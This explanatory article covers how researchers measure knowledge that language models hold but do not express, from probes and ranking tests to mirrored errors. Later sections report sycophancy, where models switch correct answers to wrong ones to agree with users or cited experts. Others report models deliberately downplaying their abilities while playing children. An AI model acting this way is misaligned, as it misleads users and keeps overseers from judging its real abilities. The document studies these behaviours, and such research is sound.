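# What larger language models say and leave unsaid, and how their hidden knowledge is measured

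## What it means for a model to know something it does not say

A large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, continues text, and it can hold information that its answers leave out. It may give the wrong word for a definition but pick the right one from a list, or get a question wrong but answer it correctly when it is reworded. Researchers call this information hidden knowledge. Engineers care about it because a model needs no further training to learn a fact it already holds, and safety researchers care because it may surface unexpectedly. People who read a lot of model text report that larger models seem to leave more unsaid than smaller ones. Checking that impression requires measuring what a model knows separately from what it says, and the available methods often give different results.

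### How a model produces an answer

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Raising the number *e* to each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

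Always picking the most probable token (greedy decoding) gives the same answer every time. Chatbots more often sample, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability, so "the" would come up about a third of the time. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors probable tokens. The program divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 to 0.95. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. The user sees one sampled answer and none of the others the model might have given.

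A model's parameters are the numbers it uses to turn text into scores. During training, the model predicts the next token of a document, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 70B model has 70 billion.

Training on documents alone yields a base model, which continues a text, such as a news story or a quiz, with more of the same kind. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In Jurafsky and Martin's account, developers first train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses that people have marked as better and worse. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, the user is talking to a character, the Assistant, whose lines the model writes, and post-training adjusts how that character responds. Many assistants also produce thinking, which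 is text a model writes for itself before its final answer.

### A right answer in second place

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters, which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. "Volvo", which counts as correct, ranked second at 0.012, or about once in a hundred answers. The fuller answer, "Volvo Buses", did not appear in 1,000 samples.

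The researchers then showed the model each candidate answer and measured the probability it gave to "True". "Volvo Buses" now scored 0.98 and "BMW" 0.94. But the wrong answer "BMW Group" also scored 0.98, so the model's verdicts did not separate right from wrong either.

The last method used the model's internal state. A model computes its scores in successive layers, and its internal state at each layer and word position is a long list of numbers. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read one property from these lists, in this case whether a proposed answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on other questions, and on this one it ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones.

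For yes-or-no questions, researchers can also measure the output margin, which is the model's score for YES minus its score for NO just before it picks one. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) showed a 0.6B model 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from given premises. The model answered YES every time, so its answers did not distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones. Its margin, however, was usually larger for the valid ones. The standard measure of this separation is AUC, the chance that a score ranks a random true case above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The margin reached an AUC of 0.89 and a probe reached 0.96. Villuri and colleagues therefore define knowing and expressing separately. A model knows a verdict to the degree that a simple probe can predict it from an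 internal state, and expresses it to the degree that the answer reveals it.

### Tests of knowing

The simplest test of what a model knows is to ask it a question and grade its free-form answer. Expressed knowledge is what the model gets right this way. Researchers can make the test more lenient by sampling repeatedly. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) credits an 8B model with latent knowledge of a biomedical term's identifier if at least one of 50 samples contains it.

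In a ranking test, the researcher supplies the answers and compares the probabilities the model gives them. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) uses puzzles such as one in which a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The model passes if it gives the coat's correct price, $1.50, a higher probability than the tempting $3, even if it would have written a different answer on its own. Ranking is particularly suited to base models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a base model that cannot reply in the format a test demands may still show the relevant competence in its probabilities.

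Multiple-choice questions show the model the options, which can help it answer. Blind guessing among four options scores 25%, and *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) subtracts this chance score before testing whether a model that cannot name a paper's authors has failed to retrieve them or never had them. Models can also rule out poor options, which is harder to correct for. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the right word in a four-option vocabulary test with a wrong one that fitted the definition fairly well. Models chose it in 28 to 41% of cases, even though they had no stored link between the word and the definition. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on the same 150 news questions with and without options, and found that the options helped all of them, by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 22% for GPT-4o-mini.

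Giving a model answer options can help or mislead it. On one item in *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of understanding long recordings, five models all picked the right timestamp from a list of four, but none could produce it without the list. On another item, all five answered correctly without options, but four of them then chose a more dramatic answer when given a list.

Of the ways to test whether a model knows a fact, having it complete a familiar text is closest to how the fact appeared in training. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) cuts off a Wikipedia passage just before the fact and lets the model continue. It also tests the same fact with plain questions in both directions and with multiple choice. One of its examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may be able to answer where Oasis first played but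 not which famous band first played at the Boardwalk.

Reading a model's internal states is appealing because it does not require the model to answer, but this is also a weakness. A probe may find information that the model does not use when it writes. And as Gekhman and colleagues point out, a probe's ability to detect wrong answers does not show that the model knows the right one.

A model can pass some of these tests and fail others on the same question. Xia and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B a definition of "unilateralism", the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting others.

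| What the researchers asked for | What Qwen2.5-72B produced |
| --- | --- |
| The word, in 21 attempts | "isolationism", 21 times |
| A choice among four options, in four different orders | "unilateralism", 4 times |
| The word, with the hint that it begins with *u* | "unilateralism", 20 times out of 20 |
| The word again, with no hint | "unilateralism", 0 times out of 20 |
| The word, with a wrong first letter as the hint | "unilateralism", 0 times out of 20 |
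| After a rejected answer: the word, or a report that it is on the tip of the tongue, or that the model does not know it | a report that it does not know the word |

Whether Qwen "knows" the word depends on the row. *Represented vs. Expressed Knowledge* (Oliver's Notes) treats "the model knows X" as shorthand for a longer claim, which must include how the knowledge was read out. Accordingly, stored knowledge is whatever some test shows that a model holds, which some papers call "encoded" knowledge. Hidden knowledge is stored knowledge that the model's ordinary answers do not express, whatever the reason.

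### Four reasons for silence

Sometimes a prompt doesn't make clear what is wanted. Someone who types "Oasis played their first gig in" may want the year, but a model that continues with "Manchester" isn't wrong. Calderon and colleagues had this problem with their completion test, because a passage can continue sensibly in several ways without mentioning the fact being tested. They added a version that keeps the passage but ends with a direct question.

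In recall failure, by contrast, the request is clear and the fact is stored, but the model cannot produce it when asked plainly. People have the same trouble when they can't remember an actor's name until somebody gives them the first letter. Qwen's trouble with "unilateralism" looks like this, although "isolationism" is arguably also a correct answer, and the letter *u* may only have indicated which of two near-synonyms was wanted. Such ambiguity explains little of the effect of first-letter hints, however. When Xia and colleagues tested all the English words that their six models had failed to name, the correct first letter raised success by 50 percentage points over a second try without it. The gain was 53 points among definitions that two judges independently rated as fitting only one word.

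A model may also be imitating someone who would not know. A novelist who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can write a schoolboy who answers Sydney. A base model does something similar when it continues a text by a confused or careless writer, because such a text is likely to contain more mistakes. Mirrored errors are errors that arise because the prompt suggests a writer or reader who would make or want them. If Anthropic is right that an assistant is also a character, post-training changes whom the model imitates, so mirrored errors remain possible.

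The remaining reason is concealment, where training or an instruction leads the model to withhold what it has stored. Jurafsky and Martin give an example of each. In training, people compare two replies to a request for help with embezzling money, and they prefer the one that calls it a felony and declines over the one that starts on fake expense reports. Training on this preference makes refusal more probable, but it isn't designed to remove what the model has learned about expense reports. An instruction can come from the system prompt, which is text that the company places before the user's own. The system prompt for Claude Opus 4 states that Claude does not provide information that could help make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

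A wrong or empty answer can look the same in all four cases, and asking the model which one applies does not help much. When Xia and colleagues let models report that a word was on the tip of the tongue, the models did so about as readily for words they could not recognise as for words they could (the odds ratio was 1.06, where 1 means no difference). Researchers instead have to vary the wording of the question, the hints, the supposed speaker or the instruction to withhold, and see how the answer changes.

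### Why failure proves less than success

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 116 times as many as GPT-2. Many early users posted questions it got wrong as evidence of what it lacked. Gwern Branwen objected in *GPT 3*, a long record of experiments with the model, under the heading "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". A failure may come from a badly written prompt, too few examples or poor sampling settings, so the test is whether any prompt works. Branwen compares this to an IQ test, where a frightened or sulking child of any ability can get a low score but nobody gets a top score by accident. On one benchmark of word meanings that Branwen cites, GPT-3 at first scored below chance, but better prompts raised its score above 70%.

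Repeated sampling shows how large the asymmetry is. If a model produces a word on one draw in ten, 20 draws will all miss it about 12% of the time, since 0.9 to the power of 20 is about 0.12. Xia and colleagues calculate that, at 95% confidence, a word missed 20 times in a row could still have a chance of up to about 14% of appearing on each draw. When they drew 20 more times, the missing word appeared for 11% of the English failures.

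A model can also answer correctly without knowing the answer. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) contrasts the nervous student who fails despite knowing the material with the cheat who passes without knowing it. The 0.6B model that always answered YES was right 600 times out of 1,200. A right answer is better evidence of knowledge the less likely it is to have come from luck, elimination or the prompt itself. One right answer in 50 attempts is therefore good evidence when the answer is a long identifier, but no evidence when it is YES. Searching for a prompt that works raises a similar problem, because a sufficiently helpful prompt contains the answer.

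How much a failure shows about a model's ability also depends on the model's size. Hu and Frank compared free answers with ranking on number patterns and on puzzles like the one about the coat, and found a larger gap in models with fewer parameters. They liken this to young children, who may fail a task because they did not understand the question. On these tasks, then, smaller models' free answers most understate what they can do, which is the opposite of what readers of model text report. But the tasks test reasoning rather than stored facts, and the comparison covers failures caused by obstacles to answering, not by imitation or concealment.

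## What close readers noticed as models grew

By 2021 the blogger nostalgebraist had run a language model bot on Tumblr through 80,138 posts, and for a long time had read every one. The bot used four models over that period, ranging from 774 million to 6.1 billion parameters. The blogger described what this reading suggested about model size in *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021), which was drafted in July 2021 and posted unfinished that November, with a note that its author no longer fully endorsed every claim.

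### Learning which mistakes to make

A base model trains on text by thousands of people, many of whom were wrong about things. To predict what a careless writer will say next, it has to predict the writer's mistakes. From this, nost concludes that much of a language model's task is "figuring out which capabilities you're not supposed to reveal right now". Prompting therefore tends to underestimate what a model can do, because a prompt doesn't guarantee that the right answer is the most likely continuation.

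Animal researchers avoid this difficulty by rewarding the behavior they want to test. To find out whether a mouse can learn a maze, they put food at the end. The equivalent for a language model, which nost calls ecological evaluation, is to train on the task itself, so that training rewards correct answers. Researchers can freeze the model and train a small classifier on top of it, or make the model part of a larger program that learns by trial and error.

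Such training might teach the ability instead of revealing it. nost doubted that this matters much, since adjusting only the bias terms, a small set of parameters, brings most of the benefit and probably just strengthens or weakens patterns the model could already recognise. A commenter raised the opposite worry, that the training might fail to bring out an ability the model has. nost agreed that the method gives only a lower bound, but thought it a better one than prompting gives, because training searches for anything in the model that helps.

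The essay's main evidence for a large gap is a comparison with BERT-Large, an older Google model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3. OpenAI had tested GPT-3 by prompting, with a few dozen solved examples at most on a typical task. On most tasks it did about as well as BERT-Large did after further training. nost argued that either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts brought out or the extra size had added very little, and that nobody knew which. In November nost corrected this, citing a paper from that March that had tuned the prompts of GPT models automatically. The tuned models matched BERTs of similar size on a standard set of language tasks, which supports the view that ordinary prompts had failed to bring out much of what the models could do. But nost knew of no such result for a model as large as GPT-3.

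The mechanism could either widen or narrow the gap between stored and expressed knowledge as models grow. A larger model should be better at inferring that a writer is ignorant and would get the answer wrong, which would widen the gap. It should also be better at inferring that the person asking wants the right answer, which would narrow it. Which effect is larger presumably depends on the prompt.

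### What the examples in a prompt do

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported that models usually performed better when the prompt included solved examples, and that larger models gained more from them. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) argued that the examples mostly indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use, whereas many readers had thought large models were learning new tasks from them. A model cannot learn French from ten sentence pairs, so if ten pairs improve its translations, it must have learned French already.

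They tested this by having two GPT-3 models, whose sizes they had to infer, translate French into English. The scores are BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation.

| Prompt | Smaller model (about 6.7B) | Larger model (about 13B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
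| Names of the two languages with colons, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| The same, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| The same, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| A sentence introducing a "masterful French translator", no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With the colon format, the larger model did as well with no examples as with ten, and better than with ten examples in OpenAI's format. A single example made both models worse. Reynolds and McDonell found that the models sometimes treated the example as the start of a story and the new sentence as its next line.

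The blogger janus extended this work in a post that nost summarises. When a prompt without examples failed, janus noticed, the model had often produced a blank line or more French instead of attempting a translation. An average score hides this, because a mixture of good translations and non-attempts can score the same as uniformly mediocre translations. On this account, much of the benefit of examples came from making the model more likely to try.

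It is hard to tell from these results, which cover one language pair and two model sizes, whether a bad prompt lowers a larger model's score more. Going from OpenAI's format to the best prompt without examples added 10.6 points for the smaller model and 14.6 for the larger one. In OpenAI's own results, however, going from no examples to 64 added 20.9 points at 6.7B and only 15.9 at 13B.

In a more extreme case, janus tested GPT-3 on sorting a list of five whole numbers. It succeeded 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in English, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with no examples but a layout like documentation for the programming language Python. The Python layout contained no extra information about how to sort, so janus inferred that GPT-3 already had the ability but that the other prompts made it harder to elicit.

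nost suspected something less general. GPT-3 might hold compressed traces of many programming tutorials, each with a short list before and after sorting, and blending them would usually put a short list in order. A prompt that looked like a tutorial would then work best because there was no general sorting ability behind it. Both accounts predict the same three percentages. They differ on what the model has stored, and longer lists or lists of unfamiliar items would help to tell them apart.

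### Presidents in second place

OpenAI researchers illustrated the effect of size with American presidents. When asked in a question-and-answer format, models with 100 million parameters answered "George Washington" for every president, while models with three billion got the order right. nost was suspicious of this example, having seen models with under a billion parameters discuss much more obscure subjects with accuracy far above chance.

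For the alternative test, nost replaced the questions with a complete list of presidents and their dates in office, from Washington to Trump. For each new name, nost recorded the probability each model gave the correct first token, based on the list up to that point, and that token's rank among all possible tokens. The small GPT-2 models seldom ranked the correct token first and gave it little probability, but it was often among their ten most likely tokens. These models would seem not to know the order of the presidents at all if they were judged only by their top answers.

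The ranks probably overstate the models' knowledge, though. The first token of a president's name is usually a first name, and three of the first twelve presidents were called John and three James. A model that predicted only that the next line starts with a common English name would often have the right token in its top ten. Running the same test on a scrambled list would show how much of the effect comes from knowledge of the order.

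If the ranks do reflect knowledge, they are evidence against the idea that larger models have more hidden knowledge. For this fact, the knowledge is hidden in the small models, and as the models grow, the right answer moves up to first place, where it is visible.

### Half marks on a math test

Readers have also tried to quantify their impressions. Gwern Branwen proposed measuring the curation ratio, the share of samples that a reader keeps as good. For poetry, Branwen read a few hundred samples from the smallest GPT-2 for each good one, and 50 to 100 from the largest. For GPT-3, the number fell to about five, or perhaps three, "once the prompt is dialed in". The ratio therefore depends on Branwen's work on the prompt as well as the model's ability.

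nost objects that the ratio is like a test score without partial credit. A student might get half of a math test wrong in several ways:

- by knowing how to do half of the questions and having no idea about the rest
- by being able to do them all but getting tired or distracted
- by being able to do them all but failing half the time at random, in a way nobody can predict or explain
- by being able to do them all but tripping over wording, so that "solve for X" goes wrong where "find X" would have gone right
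- by playing a student of some particular skill, who after one stray slip has to keep making the same mistake to stay in character.

All five students get 50%, but only the first lacks the knowledge. We expect people to fail in the first two ways, so we read a score as a measure of what somebody has learned. nost thinks language models fail in the last three ways all the time and are always playing a character. The last student's repeated mistakes are mirrored errors, which researchers have since studied by experiment. The essay's claim that these errors are common rests only on a reader's judgment.

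nost also thinks that a larger model's failures become rarer without becoming milder. One GPT-3 sample starts as a nearly word-for-word copy of the Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film. The facts are right until the plot summary, in which Bellatrix kills Dumbledore, who later turns up in the hospital wing. The text then becomes a cheerful amateur review that recommends the film for its action and humor, and ends with the word "Advertisements". A smaller model would have gone wrong sooner, but, according to nost, no worse.

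The essay compares this to the Gibbs phenomenon. When a sum of smooth waves approximates a sudden jump, it overshoots next to the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot, but its height stays at about 9% of the jump.

The essay leaves a tension unresolved. The student who plays a part has a real level of skill behind the part. But after tens of thousands of samples, nost had watched models get the same facts right, then wrong, then right again, and no longer found it natural to say that a model knows a fact at all. nost describes "stretches of success and failure at imitating ten thousand different kinds of people", with little connecting them. If this is right, a wrong answer need not hide a right one. The model would contain many partial imitations, some of which include the fact, and the prompt would determine which of them it continues.

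### Steps too small to see

nost noticed little difference when the bot's model grew from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and was willing to attribute even that to confirmation bias. After three such increases the bot did seem a little smarter, but nost could not name one thing it had learned.

nost's explanation starts from the way training scores a prediction. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Raising a probability from 1% to 2% therefore lowers the penalty by as much as raising one from 50% to 100%, and a growing model gains most by improving where it is worst. It should become passable at everything before it becomes excellent at anything, with no moment at which it suddenly understands.

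janus replied that smooth progress on single tokens can still produce sudden progress on tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 tokens and one bad token ruins it. A model that gets each token right 90% of the time will finish about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90% of the time. By November nost had also seen early results from BIG-Bench, a large collaborative set of tests, in which some tasks improved smoothly while others jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

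The essay's boldest forecasts did badly. nost expected larger models to be "highly impactful, but banal", no smarter than GPT-2 in any way that mattered, and still relatively weak at abstract reasoning. But models now solve difficult problems in mathematics and science. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* attributes this to teaching models to think before they respond, which it treats as a separate kind of scaling from training on more text.

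In the comments, nost had described reasoning as a babbler that proposes ideas and a critic that rejects most of them, and had doubted that a language model would develop the critic on its own. A model that writes out its thinking has a chance to reject a bad idea before it answers. So the forecast failed partly because developers changed the training, and the essay's observations about base models, which only continue a text, may still hold.

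### GPT-4.5 and "big model smell"

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, but Fortune (2025) reported outside estimates of up to 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 and four or five trillion for GPT-4.5. Because the model did not generate reasoning before answering, its release came closer than most at the time to testing the effect of size.

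Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had a few days' early access to GPT-4.5, and *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) quotes his notes. Two years earlier he had taken part in a hackathon to find prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5, which were hard to find. GPT-4.5 had ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and he felt he was back at the same hackathon. Everything was a little better, in ways he found hard to point to. This is close to what nost had reported about much smaller models.

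Other users were more confident. In *On GPT-4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz collected dozens of reactions and found broad agreement that the model had "big model smell", meaning a breadth and subtlety that benchmarks don't measure. One user said it had "deep pockets" of knowledge and was better than earlier models at easy questions on very obscure topics.

Results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, support that impression. GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and 37.1% incorrectly, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous general-purpose model, answered 38.2% correctly and 61.8% incorrectly. Each model's figures add up to about 100%, which suggests that neither declined many questions. GPT-4.5 therefore expressed more facts than GPT-4o, but the test can't show whether it also held more facts that it didn't express.

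Judgments of GPT-4.5's writing held up less well. Karpathy posted answers to five prompts from GPT-4.5 and an older model, and asked the public to vote without knowing which model wrote which. (Willison says the older model was GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz says it was GPT-4.) The older model won four of the five votes. Mowshowitz preferred the older model's answer on three prompts, mostly because both answers seemed bad to him. He also asked the chatbot Claude to guess which model wrote each answer and to pick the better ones, and its choices looked random.

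Five prompts are too few to show that people prefer the older model, which would win at least four about 19% of the time if each vote were a coin toss. But the result counts against the claim that the difference is obvious. Some of the newer model's admirers replied that most people can't recognise good writing. They may be right, and Mowshowitz grants that there is something real in what they call taste. He also sees that the argument can become circular if good taste just means preferring what people with good taste prefer.

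Other comparisons also found a small difference. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that testers preferred the new model to GPT-4o on 56.8% to 63.2% of queries, depending on the type. One commentator recalled that the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only 70 to 30. For TechRadar's *ChatGPT 4.5 understands subtext, but it doesn't feel like an enormous leap*, a reviewer showed three friends a poem by each model about a rainy afternoon in New York, without naming the models. Two preferred GPT-4.5's poem and one preferred GPT-4o's. The reviewer found the poems "amazingly similar".

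### What changes along with size

Someone comparing a small model with a large one usually knows which is which, and usually encountered one before the other. In notes for a planned section on this that was never written, nost suggests that people are amazed by the first model they try and attribute their amazement to its size. Those who started with GPT-3 were amazed by many things that GPT-2 could already do. nost's own first model was the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, and no later model came close to matching that shock. A reader with that history may well underrate later progress.

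Advertising influences impressions in a similar way. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced GPT-4.5 as "a different kind of intelligence" with a magic he hadn't felt before, and the company charged developers 15 times as much for its output as for GPT-4o's. People who then found the model subtly wiser had already been told what to look for. Expectations can also make impressions less favorable. The critic Gary Marcus dismissed the model on the afternoon of its release, which Mowshowitz considered too early for anyone to have an informed opinion. Karpathy himself came to distrust informal impressions, citing small samples and confirmation bias.

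Readers also put more work into models that interest them. nost guesses that the smallest GPT-2 would not do much even if somebody gave it as much attention as people were giving GPT-3, but warns that comparing the two without having tried this is a source of bias. This matters particularly for hidden knowledge, because readers find it by rewording the prompt until the model produces something unexpected. If people spend a weekend rewording prompts for a large model and five minutes on a small one, the large model will seem to have more hidden knowledge, even if both have the same amount.

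Post-training is the hardest of these influences to separate from size. Comparing GPT-2 models of different sizes largely avoids the problem, because they are base models. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o have the same training cut-off date, but OpenAI developed new post-training techniques for GPT-4.5, the larger model, using data derived from smaller ones. OpenAI says these techniques improved the model's grasp of nuance and its conversation. Users attributed those qualities, among others, to its size. One user in Mowshowitz's collection thought GPT-4.5 needed more refining, because OpenAI had spent much longer refining GPT-4o. Mowshowitz thought it more likely that OpenAI had refined GPT-4o too much.

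Readers can also mistake a pleasant style for intelligence. Thane Ruthenis, whom Willison quotes, guesses that one version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was popular mostly because it had a more appealing personality. Ruthenis at first found the summaries from OpenAI's Deep Research tool dense and intelligent, but that impression disappeared after Ruthenis learned to see through the style.

This makes sense if post-training shapes a character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) credits janus and nostalgebraist with earlier versions of that idea. nostalgebraist returned to the subject in 2025 with *the void*, an essay on the assistant as a character its developers left underspecified. A commenter on the essay insists on distinguishing the simulator, which is the language model, from the character it simulates.

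In the remark from Mowshowitz's collection that comes closest to describing a model that holds back, a user complained that GPT-4.5 spent most of its words flattering people and pretending to be ordinary, but slipped in real insights "when it thinks you aren't looking". The model may have had more to say than it usually said. But a user would see much the same thing if post-training had taught the model to flatter by habit without eliminating all of its better sentences.

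## Mistakes that follow the prompt

If a model makes some of its mistakes because the text before them suggests a careless or ignorant writer, changing that text should change the mistakes. Researchers test this by giving one model the same question in different contexts. The model's parameters stay the same, so what it has learned does too. If it answers correctly in one context and wrongly in another, the wrong answer can't come from missing knowledge, provided that the right answer wasn't luck and neither context gave it away.

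The comparison does not show why the context mattered. The prompt may contain errors that the model continues, describe a character who wouldn't know the answer, or show that the user favors a wrong one. But a very long or unusual prompt may just make the task harder. To rule this out, researchers need another context that is equally long and unusual but doesn't suggest a mistake.

### Bugs that lead to more bugs

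In 2021 OpenAI trained GPT models further on public Python code to make Codex, a model that writes programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) describes a test of whether bad code in the prompt makes Codex write bad code. The researchers wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 programming problems. One problem asks for a function that lists the planets between two given planets. The buggy version works for Jupiter and Neptune, but for Earth and Mercury it returns nothing instead of Venus, because the outer planet comes first.

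The researchers gave Codex 158 problems and tested the code it wrote. Before each problem, the prompt contained three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or none. Codex wrote worse code after buggy solutions than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, points out that the larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones, even after buggy examples. We should also expect the gap between scores with and without buggy examples to widen somewhat as models improve. If buggy examples made every model fail a third of the problems it would otherwise solve, a model that solves 9% of the problems would lose three percentage points and a larger one that solves 30% would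 lose ten, although the larger model would be no more likely to imitate the bugs.

OpenAI's researchers considered whether Codex did worse after buggy examples only because they looked unlike its training data. They thought this unlikely because the training code came from GitHub, where such bugs are common. The argument is reasonable, but the experiment had no equally strange prompt without bugs for comparison.

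*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer experiment with such a control. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it receives one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, so they could do the task. The researchers then replaced each model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong.

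With an error-free history, smaller models did somewhat worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, which shows the effect of length alone. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. But planted errors lowered the accuracy of small and large models alike, and more errors lowered it further, so greater size did not remove the tendency to continue a record of mistakes.

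Thinking kept earlier mistakes from causing new ones, at least in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. These models stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, and they did not refer back to those answers while thinking. Deleting the history also helped models that don't think, so thinking may work mainly by keeping the model's attention on the current step.

In real software, a model can also reproduce a bug that is not in the prompt. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) had seven models fill in code at places where programmers had once made a mistake. The models wrote correct code about as often as buggy code, and 44.44% of their bugs were identical to the programmer's. The models may have memorized these bugs from training, or the same mistake may be easy to make at that point in the program.

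*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) sorted pairs of buggy and fixed code by which version appeared in the models' training data. In every group, the models wrote the bug more often than the fix, even though the training data contained more fixes overall. But when the researchers supplied both versions and compared the least likely token in each, the fix's token usually had the higher probability. The gap between what the models favored by this measure and what they wrote hardly differed between models of 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters.

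### Popular falsehoods

Ordinary text contains popular errors as well as bugs. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests models on more than 800 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions such as conspiracy theories. A human participant gave true answers to 94% of the questions. The best model gave false but informative answers to 42%, compared with 6% for the human.

Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The smaller models' answers were also less informative, and a model can avoid falsehoods by saying very little, but the same pattern appeared when the models only had to choose among given answers. In that test, the six-billion-parameter model was 12% less truthful than the 125-million-parameter one, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

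This benchmark's questions appear in only one context, so the results cannot show whether a model that repeats a myth has learned that it is false. The model may be imitating people who believe the myth, or it may have learned the myth as a fact. *Bigger, Not Necessarily Better*, in Communications of the ACM, lists the result under unwanted imitation of training data, which covers both possibilities.

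The trend with size has since reversed. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that models larger than those in the original study do better on TruthfulQA as they grow, and that most leading models now score well on tests of this kind. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that training after the base stage changed accuracy on TruthfulQA by up to 17 points, but by only a few points on three other sets of questions. The 2021 result therefore describes early, smaller models that developers had not yet trained much to be truthful.

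### Playing a child

The prompts for Codex only implied a bad programmer, but in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in conversations with a parent. In one task, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child has to say where Maxi will look when he returns. Most three-year-olds say the drawer, because they don't consider that Maxi didn't see the move. Most children get it right by four and a half. In the other task, the child finds pencils in a candy box and has to guess what a twin sister will expect to find inside.

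Across 1,296 conversations, older simulated children gave more correct answers and used more complex language. The simulated six-year-olds usually answered correctly, so the models could solve the tasks. The researchers left irrelevant replies out of the accuracy calculation, which removed the most obvious cases of confusion. Many of the younger children's mistakes therefore came from the role the models were playing.

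Some prompts gave no age and began with about 100 lines of a real conversation between a parent and a child. The models still adjusted their answers to the child's way of speaking. This is a clear case of mirrored errors, because nobody had asked the models to do badly.

The imitation was far from perfect. On the chocolate task, GPT-4 often answered correctly even when simulating a one-year-old. GPT-4 is stronger than GPT-3.5 but also had different post-training, so the study can't show which difference made it too accurate. In one conversation, a simulated two-year-old gives the correct answer, "Cupboard!" A note then wrongly explains this answer as the mistake of a child too young to understand other people's beliefs.

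### Agreeing with the user

A chatbot may also tell users what they seem to want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) measured how often models agree with opinions that a user has stated. Larger models repeated the user's preferred answer more often, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts. Large base models already did this, and training on human feedback neither increased nor removed it.

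Other researchers have had mixed results reproducing this. Yao and colleagues note that Wei and colleagues found the same growth with size in Google's PaLM models in 2023. Also in 2023, nostalgebraist repeated one of the tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later models, which had post-training, clearly agreed with the user.

Opinions are also a poor test of hidden knowledge, because there is no correct answer for the model to hold back. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, used factual questions instead. They tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. They kept a question only if the model could answer it correctly in its own words at least once in 20 attempts and preferred the right answer to a plausible wrong one. For half of the questions they kept, the model had succeeded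 at least 19 times. They then asked again with a sentence added to the prompt.

| What the added text did | Right answers that changed to the wrong one |
| --- | --- |
| An expert endorsed the wrong answer | 55% |
| The user was very sure of it | 47% |
| A random person endorsed it | 46% |
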